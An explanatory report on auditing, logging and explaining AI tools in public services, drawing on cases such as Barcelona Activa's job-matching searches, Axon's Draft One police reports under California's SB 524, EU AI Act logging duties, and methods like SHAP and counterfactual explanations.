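# Auditing and modifying AI tools in public services, and the limits set by vendor secrecy

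## What it means to audit and modify an AI tool in a public service

Public services use software to work out who qualifies for a benefit, which reports of child neglect need a visit, and which job seekers an employer hears about. These programs may apply written rules, calculate a statistical risk or produce text, and private companies build many of them. Auditing such a tool means using evidence to assess the tool, and the way people use it, against stated criteria. Modifying it means changing it so that it produces different results in future cases. Both require records, technical access and legal rights. A public body that has bought its software may lack all three, sometimes because nobody kept the records and sometimes because the seller protects the product's workings as a trade secret. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder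 takes reasonable steps to protect.

The operator is the professional who uses the tool in individual cases, such as a caseworker, probation officer, job counsellor or police officer. The agency is the public body that puts the tool to use and answers for its decisions (the "deployer" in EU law). The vendor is the company that builds or supplies the tool (the "provider" in EU law). An outside auditor may also examine the tool. The affected person is the one whose benefit, bail or job is at stake.

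### A candidate who does not appear

Barcelona Activa, the economic development agency of Barcelona's city council, matches registered job seekers with employers. When an employer sends in a vacancy, one of the agency's analysts turns what the employer wants into filters and keywords and searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The analyst then reads the profiles that come back and draws up a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) traces this process through records from September 2017 to September 2022.

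Suppose a job seeker with the right experience is missing from the results. The analyst may have set a filter that removed her, since the platform allows filtering by sex and age. The keywords may not have matched the words in her profile, or the platform's own matching may have left her out. The employer's requirements may have excluded her before anyone searched, or she may never have been in the database. To find out which happened, somebody would need the search terms, the filters, the list of people the search left out, and the matching method. Barcelona Activa had none of these, because nobody recorded the analysts' keywords, their filter choices or who was in the excluded pool, and the vendor did not disclose its matching method to the agency or the auditor.

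Vendor secrecy explains only part of this gap. Analysts could have recorded their keywords without help from TalentClue. The gap also affects whole groups. Galdón-Clavell found nobody aged 55 or over at any stage of the data, and could not tell whether registration, searches, employers or a data-cleaning rule had excluded that age group.

What each party can see and change in an arrangement like this one looks roughly as follows.

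| Party | Normally sees | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The case, the search, the results that come back | Search terms, filters, the decision in this case |
| Agency | Whatever records it keeps, plus the vendor's documentation | Working rules, record-keeping, any settings the vendor exposes, the contract |
| Vendor | Code, matching logic, its own test results | The tool itself |
| Outside auditor | What the agency and the vendor hand over | Nothing directly; the auditor reports and recommends |
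| Affected person | Their own details and perhaps the outcome | Their own details; they can object where the law lets them |

No row covers the entire path. The vendor can read its own matching logic but cannot see why an analyst passed over a profile, and in Barcelona the agency did not systematically receive the employers' final choices. An organisation that runs another company's model usually has more evidence than this. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it typically holds usage logs, the instructions in force, the document stores that the model searches, and traces of any actions the model took, but not the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine its output) or its training data.

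### Audit, explanation, override and modification

The missing candidate probably wants an explanation of which filter, keyword or ranking rule kept her off the list for this vacancy. An override, in which an operator rejects or replaces the tool's result in one case, would help her more. Here, the analyst could simply add her name by hand. But an analyst has to notice a fault before overriding it, and a good candidate missing from the list is harder to notice than a bad one who appears on it.

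An override also leaves the tool unchanged, so the same search will drop the next candidate like her unless the tool or the way it is used is modified. The agency can make some modifications itself, such as forbidding analysts to filter by age or adopting a standard vocabulary for keywords. TalentClue also lets users choose the criteria that order the results. The vendor would have to change how the platform matches a profile to a query.

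Overrides can help show where a tool goes wrong, but operators do not use them evenly over time. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model overrides as a budget that frontline workers draw on over time, and found that override rates were highest on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. If this pattern is general, the absence of an override on a Friday in the last month of the fiscal year does not show that the tool's recommendation was good.

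An audit examines many cases together and can succeed without explaining any single one. The Barcelona audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. It could measure who reached the shortlists, but it could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based assessment against standards set beforehand. They also recognise internal audits by an organisation's own staff, though outsiders tend to trust these less.

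An AI tool is auditable when the records, access and documentation needed for an audit are available. Auditability differs from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which is whether people can understand how it works. An agency could publish every rule in its benefits software and still be unable to reconstruct last year's decisions because it never logged the inputs. Auditors can also test a model that no one fully understands if they have its past inputs and outputs and a standard for judging them.

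### Rule programs, risk scores and language models

Where to look for an error depends on the type of tool. A rule program applies written conditions, such as eligibility rules, and does not learn from data. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the benefits systems of Florida, Texas and California as examples, and traces their failures mostly to wrongly coded rules and to software that distorted policy. A rule coded exactly as intended can also have unintended effects. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral, but it may deny the benefit to women on maternity leave. Although each rule is readable by itself, thousands of interacting rules may be too complex for anyone to follow.

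A risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a case to estimate the chance of some outcome. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Rystrøm and colleagues describe it as a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a family by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. The weights come from historical child welfare records, not from rules someone typed in, so an auditor can't find a fault by proofreading the rules. The fault may lie in the records, the choice of outcome to predict, the weights, or the score at which staff decide to act.

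An auditor can usefully read the weights of a logistic regression, but not those of a more complex model. Amazon trained a CV-screening model on ten years of CVs, then scrapped it after it marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. The bias came from many weak signals together rather than any single line of the model, and testers could find it only by examining the model's behaviour.

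Staff use language models, which generate text, to draft, summarise, search or recommend. A company has usually trained the model for general purposes before any agency gives it a task. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside general-purpose models, told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Such a mistake can come from the training data, the model's design or the agency's instructions, and Rystrøm and colleagues stress how hard it is to tell which. If the tool looks things up before answering, the mistake can also come from the retrieved documents. Asking the model why it gave an answer does not reliably identify the cause, because its explanation is also generated text and may not reflect what produced the answer.

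Their typology has five classes instead of the three used here. It splits risk scores by whether experts can read the model, and it adds a separate class for agentic systems, which are language models that take actions in other software. A fault in an agentic system may lie in a sequence of steps that are each defensible on their own.

TalentClue is hard to classify. Its filters behave like a rule-based program, but the vendor did not disclose whether its ranking uses exact matching, approximate text search, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, or some mixture. Barcelona Activa therefore had no explanation of individual results and could not tell what kind of mistake to look for.

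### Discretion, and who holds it

Statutes leave open questions such as whether an applicant is employable, or whether parents are refusing to support their child's studies or are unable to. Traditionally, the official handling the case decided. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over the benefits and sanctions citizens receive. He held that these employees' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out" (quoted in Bovens and Zouridis, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, 2002).

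Public law both grants and limits this discretion. Bovens and Zouridis explain that officials in continental Europe must prepare decisions carefully, treat like cases alike and act proportionately. Superiors check their work, and citizens can object and then go to court. Most democracies also require the administration to give reasons for important decisions. An official who relies on a result that nobody can explain will struggle to meet that obligation, which stays with the official and the agency no matter who wrote the software.

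Bovens and Zouridis studied how computers changed this arrangement in two Dutch services. Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of their applicants and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave young women less, reasoning that a girl could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officials did little but accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, software made the decision, and a person looked at the file only if the student objected. Traffic fines were similarly automated in 1990. A prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine on proof that a road sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this under the automated system.

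They argue that discretion in these services moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned statutes into algorithms and decision trees, and who had to settle what each vague term would mean. In one case, the designers built a reading of the students' travel-expense rules into the software that the administrative court later rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, every file is wrong until someone notices, whereas an official who misreads it gets only some files wrong.

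The change had benefits, as the story about sewing suggests. Research cited in the paper found that expert systems raised the legal quality of decisions in comparable agencies. The thesis covers only "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law. The paper leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

Later work partly supports the thesis. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report that software settled 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. They include data analysts among those who now hold discretion. But they also describe studies in which frontline staff kept some discretion, for instance by controlling what they entered into the system. One study concluded that automation had hidden discretion at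 the operational level rather than shifted it. Barcelona's analysts fit that description well, because their choice of keywords shaped every search and nobody could see it.

In the Dutch cases, the designers mostly worked within or for the state's own executive agencies. When a public body buys a tool, a company's engineers make some of the same choices, and they owe the citizen no reasons. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) gives the example of a public personnel officer with poor training, little time and a manager who wants everyone to use the applicant-rating software. The officer can honestly say why she relied on the rating and still be unable to justify it. The paper concludes that if the public may demand answers from her but not from the developer, answerability exists "only formally, but not substantially".

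Bringing operators and developers together helps, within limits. *Public Organizations in Transition* (Van Krimpen, 2026) studied public organisations in which the two groups worked together on AI systems. Contact reduced some of the barriers between them, but deep differences in language and understanding persisted, and a new divide opened between users who had taken part and those who had not. Staff came to understand the systems better, mainly through organisational learning rather than greater transparency of the model. In another part of the research, inspectors expected generative AI to make their tacit professional knowledge matter more. This forecast comes from a workshop and interviews, so it provides little evidence yet about daily use. An agency that buys a finished product may never get to hold these conversations with its developers.

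### Levels of access

What an auditor can find out depends on the access the vendor and the agency allow. Black-box access lets an auditor only submit inputs and see outputs. An auditor could, for example, enter two job seekers who differ only in age and compare their places on the list. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited.

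White-box access is permission to inspect a model's internals, such as its weights and its internal activity as it handles an input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also includes permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further to see what changes. The paper uses a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for access to the material around the model: source code, training data, documentation, details of how an organisation uses the system, and the results of the developer's own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also lists system logs, internal reports and interviews with staff as sources. In a public service, access to documents, data and staff can matter more than access to the model, because the model's weights don't contain information such as the keywords an analyst used.

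Papers define "grey-box" access differently. For Casper and colleagues it means a partial view of the model's internals, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it for access to logs and prompts without any view of the internals. Anyone reading a report of a grey-box audit therefore has to check what the auditors had access to. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, find that internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors grey-box access, and independent researchers and ordinary users only black-box access. An agency that bought its tool fits none of these groups neatly, because it is responsible for the system as an internal team would be but may see no more of the model than an ordinary user.

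"Black box" can refer to an auditor's level of access or, as Rystrøm and colleagues use it, to a model so complex that even experts cannot follow its logic. A vendor that withholds the weights of a simple logistic regression gives black-box access to a model that a statistician could otherwise read easily. With an open-weights language model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, an auditor can inspect every number and still not know why the model wrote a given sentence. A contract or court order can make a vendor disclose the regression's weights, but it would not make the language model's numbers easier to interpret.

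## Reconstructing how a past result was produced

A decision record is stored data that lets someone reconstruct one past result. It shows which facts went in, which version of the tool was running and what the operator did with the answer. Those details disappear unless somebody stores them at the time.

### One benefit case, field by field

In this invented example, a woman who lives with her son applies for a housing allowance, and a rule program proposes to refuse it. A full record might look like this.

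| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Household of two, from the population register. Rent €780, from the lease she uploaded. March income €1,690, from the payroll register: €845 on 2 March and €845 on 30 March |
| Rule version | Housing allowance rules, release 4.2, in use since 1 January 2026 |
| Settings | Income limit for two people: €1,400 a month. Income period: calendar month |
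| Raw output | Refuse. Reason code 17, income above limit by €290 |
| What the operator saw | "Income €1,690, above limit. Proposal: refuse." No payment dates on the screen |
| What the operator did, and why | Accepted the proposal on 9 April at 10:42. Reason box empty |
| Final decision | Refusal, with a letter sent the same day |

Her employer pays her every four weeks, and two paydays fell in March. Over a year her pay averages about €915 a month (845 × 13 ÷ 12), far below the limit. The payments in the record are real, the sum is right, and the program applied its rule as coded. The problem is the setting that counts income by calendar month. Without the record, nobody would know to ask a lawyer whether the law requires that setting.

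The diagnosis changes if a field is missing from the record. If the file shows only the total income, the refusal looks correct. Without a copy of the screen, a reviewer might blame the caseworker for overlooking two dates that the software never showed her.

The record also has to hold copies of the inputs, because a link to a register shows only what the register contains now. If the payroll office later moved the second payment into April, a reviewer who followed the link would find an income of €845, which would not explain the refusal. The record also needs copies of the tables of rates and limits, because agencies typically update them every year.

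The record for a risk score also needs to include the probability that the software converted into the score, the threshold at which staff act, and any value the software filled in because the real one was missing. The record for a search tool needs to include the query and the list of people the tool left out. Nobody kept either of these at Barcelona Activa.

### What a language model adds

Suppose the same agency uses a language model to draft the refusal letter, and the letter gives the woman four weeks to object when the law gives her six. The inputs in the table don't explain this mistake, so the record needs more fields.

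One field is the instructions, which usually come in layers. The vendor writes standing instructions, the agency adds a template for refusal letters, and the caseworker types a request. An agency can store its own layers without asking anyone, but it may never see the vendor's. Another field is the retrieved documents, which the tool looked up before it wrote. Here it found a guidance page from before the objection period changed. The record should contain the passage itself and its date, since the agency may have corrected the page by the time anyone investigates.

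Tool calls are requests that a model sends to other software, such as a query to the payroll register. The record should include each call and its reply, in order. If the register returned "€1,690" with no dates, the model could not have noticed the double payday.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and vendors differ in whether they release all of this text, a summary or nothing. The record should state which of these the agency received, because a summary is new text that may leave out the step that mattered. Even the full text is weak evidence of what caused an answer, but it can help an investigator decide where to look. For example, if it cites a four-week period from the guidance, the investigator can check the stored passage.

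### The dispute over AI-written police reports

Axon, an American company that makes police body cameras and Tasers, sells a product called Draft One that writes police reports. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer corrects the text, fills the gaps, signs a statement taking responsibility for it and moves it into the department's records system.

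In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation of Draft One that drew on police records and Axon's manuals. EFF found that the product saved neither the model's first draft nor any later version, so once an officer had copied the text out and closed the window, nobody could tell which sentences the model had written and which the officer had. Axon chose not to save drafts. Its product manager for generative AI told a panel that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices.

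Departments also struggled to find out which reports had involved AI. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure sentence in each report and could search for it. When the police in Frederick, Colorado, had the same difficulty, Axon exported the data for them. The company tracked the reports internally, according to EFF's guide to requesting such records.

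In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that Draft One mirrors the long-standing practice of keeping only the final, approved report, and that officers remain fully responsible for the content. Another Axon executive compared it to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every draft. EFF answered that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed one, has two authors.

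EFF is a critic that wants police to stop using AI for reports altogether, but Axon's own manager confirmed the central fact. EFF also has the better argument about the first draft. Unlike an officer's abandoned sentences, which reveal little about a product, the model's draft is the product's output, and a department can't measure how often it is wrong after discarding it. Axon's analogy to ordinary drafting fits the officer's later edits better. In a June 2025 document for agencies that share data with it, Axon (2025) described comparing the Draft One text with the final submitted report and storing the results, so it evidently saw some value in that comparison too.

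Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recounts how report-writing software in Heber City, Utah, produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. That mistake is obvious without a saved draft. A draft that attributes one man's words to another is much easier to miss, and if the error ends up in the signed report, a saved copy of the draft shows whether it was already there when the officer started editing.

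### What California now requires

California responded with SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the California Penal Code. A police report written wholly or partly with AI must name the program and carry a disclosure, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. For as long as the department keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used to produce the report. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, which presumably makes it harder for a defence lawyer to present the model's wording as the officer's earlier account.

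As introduced, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) would have required an audit trail from any program that generated a draft, interim or final report. The California Legislature's analysis *SB 524* (2025) lists a narrower audit trail among the later amendments. A police union lobby that opposed the bill told the radio station KVPR (2025) that the signed version was an improvement.

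Draft One could not comply as it stood. After the signing, EFF pointed out that either Axon would have to change the product or officers would have to save the drafts themselves. Axon changed the product, and its release notes (Axon, 2025) announced draft retention for December 2025, only for American state and local police, citing new legislation. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, shows how much of a decision record the product now covers.

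| Field | Draft One, May 2026 | Required by section 13663 |
|---|---|---|
| Who requested the draft | Logged | Yes |
| Footage behind the draft | Logged by evidence number | Yes |
| Officer's spoken or typed notes | Logged only that there were some | No |
| Model version | Not among the listed log entries | No, only the program's name |
| Settings | Changes logged in detail | No |
| The model's first draft | Kept if the department switches retention on | Yes |
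| Officer's edited versions | Not kept | No |
| Officer's sign-off | Logged with its full wording | Yes, a signature on the report |

The most awkward gap is the officer's notes, which Axon doesn't store. Before the software writes anything, an officer can type or dictate extra details, or even skip the footage and supply only notes. The model then works the notes into the narrative. A threatening gesture described in the saved first draft may therefore have come from the officer's notes, or the model may have inferred it from the audio. The statute defines a first draft as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", which poorly fits a draft that can include details the officer supplied.

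Draft retention is off by default. Axon says it does not want to store drafts automatically before departments have updated their policies. A department that turns retention on can still break the law by accident, because another setting deletes each draft along with its footage. If the department keeps reports longer than footage, that setting deletes drafts too early, and Axon warns such departments in its guide to leave it off. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* repeats the statutory duties as department policy, but somebody still has to configure the software to match.

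One of EFF's findings is now out of date, because administrators can download a report of Draft One use across all officers. The law may have a gap. It covers software that drafts narratives from camera recordings or enhances a dictated report, so it seems not to apply when an officer types notes into a general chatbot.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse any police narrative written with AI assistance, according to EFF. McWhinney (2026) reports in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* that San Diego's police prohibited AI-written reports earlier in 2026, but in July asked vendors for information about products that write them, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million.

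### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers far more kinds of tool than the Californian law but is much less specific about what to keep. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, and the duties for these systems start in December 2027. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the vendor monitor the system after the sale, and allow the agency to monitor it in operation. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

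Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the agency. Each must keep only the logs under its control, and other EU or national law can set a different period. If the vendor hosts the tool and the logs stay on its servers, the agency may have no logs to keep.

A vendor could comply with all of this and still leave the agency unable to fill in the housing record. Article 12 does not list reconstructing one person's result among the purposes of logging, and the system's automatic logs may not include the caseworker's screen and reasons. The Act also does not treat software as AI if it only executes rules that people wrote, so it would probably not require a log for the housing program. Even where the Act applies, six months is short. If a claimant learns in November that her refusal in April was doubtful, the vendor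 and the agency may both have lawfully deleted the logs by then, unless national rules on administrative files require them to be kept longer.

Verma and colleagues group Article 12 with Articles 11 and 18, which cover technical documentation. The vendor must keep this documentation, including a description of the changes it made to the system, available to the national authorities for ten years. The agency has no automatic right to the whole file.

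Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards that cover logging, among other topics, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft late that year. Verma and colleagues also found that nobody had clearly specified or rigorously enforced documentation requirements for AI. Until a logging standard applies, vendors can claim to satisfy Article 12 with logs that differ greatly in how much they record.

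### Why a rerun can give a different answer

Reconstructing a result means finding out how it was produced. A stronger check is to reproduce it, which means running the tool again on the same inputs and getting the same result, but this often fails.

Rerunning a rule program with the same release, inputs and settings should reproduce a past result, provided somebody kept the old release and the old rate tables. The same is true of a risk score if the agency or vendor has also kept the model's weights and the code that prepares the data.

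Results from hosted language models are harder to reconstruct. The vendor may update a model without changing its name, so that a rerun in June uses different weights from the original run in April. It may also retire the old model, after which nobody outside the company can run it. The software around the model changes too. Axon has described a planned feature for Draft One that would learn a department's style rules from pairs of drafts and finished reports, keep the rules and delete the pairs within six hours. After such an update, the same footage could produce a different draft even though the underlying model had not changed.

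The results can also vary when nothing has changed. A language model writes text in small pieces. For each piece, it calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software picks one, usually partly by chance. One different pick early on can change the rest of the text. An agency can often turn off the random choice, so that the software always takes the most likely candidate, but a hosted model's output may still vary because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend slightly on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A hosting company processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which numbers are added. When two candidates are almost tied, the tiny difference can determine which one the software picks.

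Nobody can count on generating the same raw output again later, so it has to go into the record when it is produced. EFF made a related complaint that if an officer used Draft One to generate several drafts from the same recording, nobody could check afterwards whether the model had interpreted the audio differently each time.

Reruns can be useful even when some disagree with the record, because they show how typical the original result was. If an agency reruns a case twenty times on the same version of the tool and gets the original recommendation nineteen times, that recommendation was at least typical. If it gets the original recommendation only twice, the claimant's result depended largely on luck, and the agency has a good reason to review the case.

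### Pinning the version and replaying old cases

Version pinning means using one fixed version of a model until the agency agrees to change it. This prevents silent updates and gives the version field in the decision record a definite meaning. It works only if it covers everything that affects the result, including the instructions, the document store and, for a tool like Draft One, the transcription software. Pinning preserves the old version's faults and security holes, and a vendor will not host an old model forever. An agency therefore needs notice of each change and a period in which it can run both versions. It may also need its own copies. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions requires departments to obtain all released versions of proprietary components.

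The notice is of little use unless the agency tests the new version. It can do this with a fixed set of reference cases, which it replays through the old and the new version after each update, comparing the results. Say it draws 500 cases at random from last year's decisions and 20 of them come out differently. That is 4 per cent. Because the 500 are a sample, the share among all cases could be somewhat lower or higher. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the range:

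(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.04, n is 500, and z is 1.96, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 2.6 to 6.1 per cent. For an agency that decides 20,000 cases a year, the update would change roughly 520 to 1,220 of them.

The interval holds only for a random sample. Agencies will also want to include rare and difficult cases, such as claimants with two paydays in a month, but those belong in a separate set with its own count. Somebody also has to read the 20 cases whose results changed, because a changed result is not necessarily worse. If the new version corrected 18 old mistakes, the agency should probably accept it. If it turned 18 grants into refusals for no good reason, or if all 20 claimants are on four-weekly pay, the 4 per cent figure understates the problem.

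With a language model, the agency should first run the old version twice on the same cases to see how many results change by chance. Suppose 15 of the 500 results differ between the two runs. Then 20 changes after an update are hardly evidence that the update had an effect, since chance could easily produce a difference of five. The agency also has to decide what counts as a change. Two letters can differ in every sentence and still give the same amount and deadline, so it makes more sense to compare those than the wording.

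If no changes turn up in 500 random cases, the true share of changed cases could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, which is 120 people a year in the same agency.

### What the records cost

Text records need little storage. If a record with its retrieved passages takes up 100 kilobytes, 200,000 decisions a year fill 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Audio and video need far more space, though police departments already keep much of their footage as evidence. Managing the records is harder than storing them, because somebody must set deletion dates, answer disclosure requests and remove a sealed case from every place where a copy exists. In Axon's system, for instance, redacting a narrative when a case is partially sealed deletes the original AI drafts entirely, unless the department has downloaded them first.

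Privacy is a more serious objection. A decision record brings together facts that used to be in separate registers, and a language model's log may contain whole documents about other people that the tool happened to retrieve. Records can also be kept too long. Draft One drafts with no linked evidence, for example, cannot be deleted. Reference cases raise the same problem, because replaying them means keeping real people's data long after their cases have closed. Removing names helps, although an unusual household may still be recognisable. Invented cases avoid the problem but tend to miss oddities that nobody thought of, such as a double payday.

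The record can also show how long the operator looked at a case, how often she disagreed with the tool and what reason she gave. Some of this is legitimate oversight. For example, Draft One's log shows when an officer requests a draft for a type of case that the department has blocked, then changes the incident type and tries again. But managers can also use the same data to score productivity, and a caseworker who knows that her manager counts overrides may make fewer of them or write reasons that protect her more than they inform anyone.

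Staff can satisfy such measures without doing the work. Departments can require officers to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words in a Draft One text before submitting it, but the software counts moved words as changes. An officer in a hurry can therefore meet the quota by rearranging sentences and leave a false statement uncorrected. An agency that wants honest entries would do better to give auditors the individual records and managers only totals, and to agree with staff beforehand on when anyone may look up a named person.

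## Checking the reasons for a single result

A complete decision record shows a tool's inputs and outputs. An operator who has to sign the decision also wants to know why those inputs led to that output, and the law may entitle the affected person to ask as well. Some explanations describe the model's actual computation. Others are approximations that separate software produces afterwards, and these can misrepresent how the model reached its result even when the result is correct.

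### Rules and points that an operator can follow

In the invented housing case, the rule program refused the allowance with reason code 17, income above the limit by €290. The code identifies the rule that fired, meaning the rule whose conditions the case met. A fuller trace would have three steps:

1. Add up the payments dated 1 to 31 March: €845 + €845 = €1,690.
2. Look up the income limit for two people: €1,400.
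3. Compare them. €1,690 is higher, so refuse with code 17.

Both the code and the trace describe the actual computation, but the code covers only step 3. The mistake is in step 1, which treats the pay from two four-weekly paydays as one month's normal income. A caseworker who sees all three steps has a fair chance of noticing it. Even the full trace leaves out rules that the program never reached. If the program stops at the first ground for refusal, it may never test whether the applicant qualifies for an exemption. A trace also can't show an exemption that the programmers forgot to include.

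An additive score allows a similar check. *Better Together?* (2024), a study of how novices discuss such a system, uses a fictional job seeker, Harald G., a 49-year-old waiter with a bad knee. He has been out of work for long periods, partly because he was caring for his mother. His caring duties have ended, and he is highly motivated. The system groups people by their estimated chance of employment, with anyone below 25 per cent in the low group. With invented weights, his score might look like this.

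| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.3 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.1 |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.3 |
| Employed for less than 75 per cent of the last four years | −0.9 |
| Health impairment | −0.8 |
| Total | −1.2 |

The model converts the total into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.2), which is about 23 per cent, so Harald goes into the low group. Anyone with a calculator can repeat this. Someone reading the list could spot a wrong entry, such as a health problem that belongs to another client, or a factor that should not count. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) cites a review of child-welfare tools that used a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict maltreatment. A caseworker who saw points for that factor on the screen could at least question whether parents who argue are more likely to harm their children.

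The list doesn't show why Harald has a gap in employment. The field for caring duties correctly reads "no", because his mother no longer needs his care, and the gap lowers his score by 0.9 points, as it would anyone else's. One person's score also can't show whether 0.9 is the right weight.

### Estimated contributions for a complex model

Some models have no list of points to display. XGBoost, a common method for risk scores, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and the effect of one factor can depend on several others. Software can still estimate how much each factor contributed to a result, most often with a method called SHAP. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a game theory method for fairly dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It treats the factors as the players and the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction as the payoff.

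In an invented example, a model predicts long-term unemployment from two factors, and its average prediction is 30 per cent. If the software has only the fact that a woman is over 56, the prediction averages 40 per cent. If it has only the fact that she receives a social integration subsidy, the prediction averages 50 per cent. With both facts, it is 80 per cent. How much each fact adds depends on which one comes first, so the method averages each fact's contribution over the possible orders.

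| Order | Age adds | Subsidy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 10 (from 30 to 40) | 40 (from 40 to 80) |
| Subsidy first | 30 (from 50 to 80) | 20 (from 30 to 50) |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The general formula for the contribution of factor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of factors that leaves out i, n is the number of factors, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the factors in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

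The two contributions, 20 and 30, add up to the 50-point difference between this woman's prediction and the average. A counsellor could use them to spot an odd factor or a wrong age. But the display does not show that 20 of the 50 points arise only because she is both over 56 and on the subsidy.

The figures also depend on which other factors are in the data. Suppose the data also include year of birth, which gives the model the same information as age. No prediction changes, but age falls from 20 points to about 8, year of birth gets another 8, and the subsidy rises to about 33. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, warn that this can lower a legally protected characteristic in the ranking and make it look less important than it is. They also point out that the average prediction, the baseline for every contribution, need not correspond to any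 real person, and that users easily mistake a statement about the model for one about the world. For example, the fact that being over 56 raised the model's prediction does not show that it makes a given woman harder to employ.

For tree models, software can calculate Shapley values exactly. They remain a summary made afterwards, because the model never went through these steps.

### The smallest change that would alter the result

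A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the facts that would have produced a different result. Among cases where the model gives a different answer, the software looks for the one closest to the real case. For Harald, a fuller employment history would raise the estimate to about 43 per cent, and a healthy knee would raise it to about 40. Either change would move him into the medium group. Which change the software shows depends on how its designer measured closeness.

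In the housing case, a program that varies only amounts would report that the applicant needed €290 less income. A program that also varies dates would find that the refusal disappears if her second payment arrives two days later, on 1 April. No competent caseworker would accept a refusal that depends on two days, so the second explanation exposes the faulty setting. Both counterfactuals are true of the tool if the software ran the real model on the altered case. However, neither describes how the tool reached the original result, and each omits every factor that its altered case leaves unchanged.

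*Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability* (2023) recommends counterfactual explanations for employment services because people naturally explain outcomes this way. It also warns that these explanations can lead users to trust a model that is partly wrong.

### A language model's sources and written reasoning

The refusal letter in the housing case gave the woman four weeks to object instead of six. If the draft links the deadline to the guidance passage it came from, the caseworker can open the passage and see that the guidance is out of date. People seem to want this kind of check. In an experiment for *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024), several participants asked for a direct connection between the explanation and the CV or vacancy.

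The evidence a link provides depends on whether the search software or the model produced it. Search software can log which passages it gave the model, and this log accurately shows what the model received, but not what it used. If the model writes the reference as part of its answer, the cited passage may not support the sentence. Neither kind of link shows whether the search missed a relevant document.

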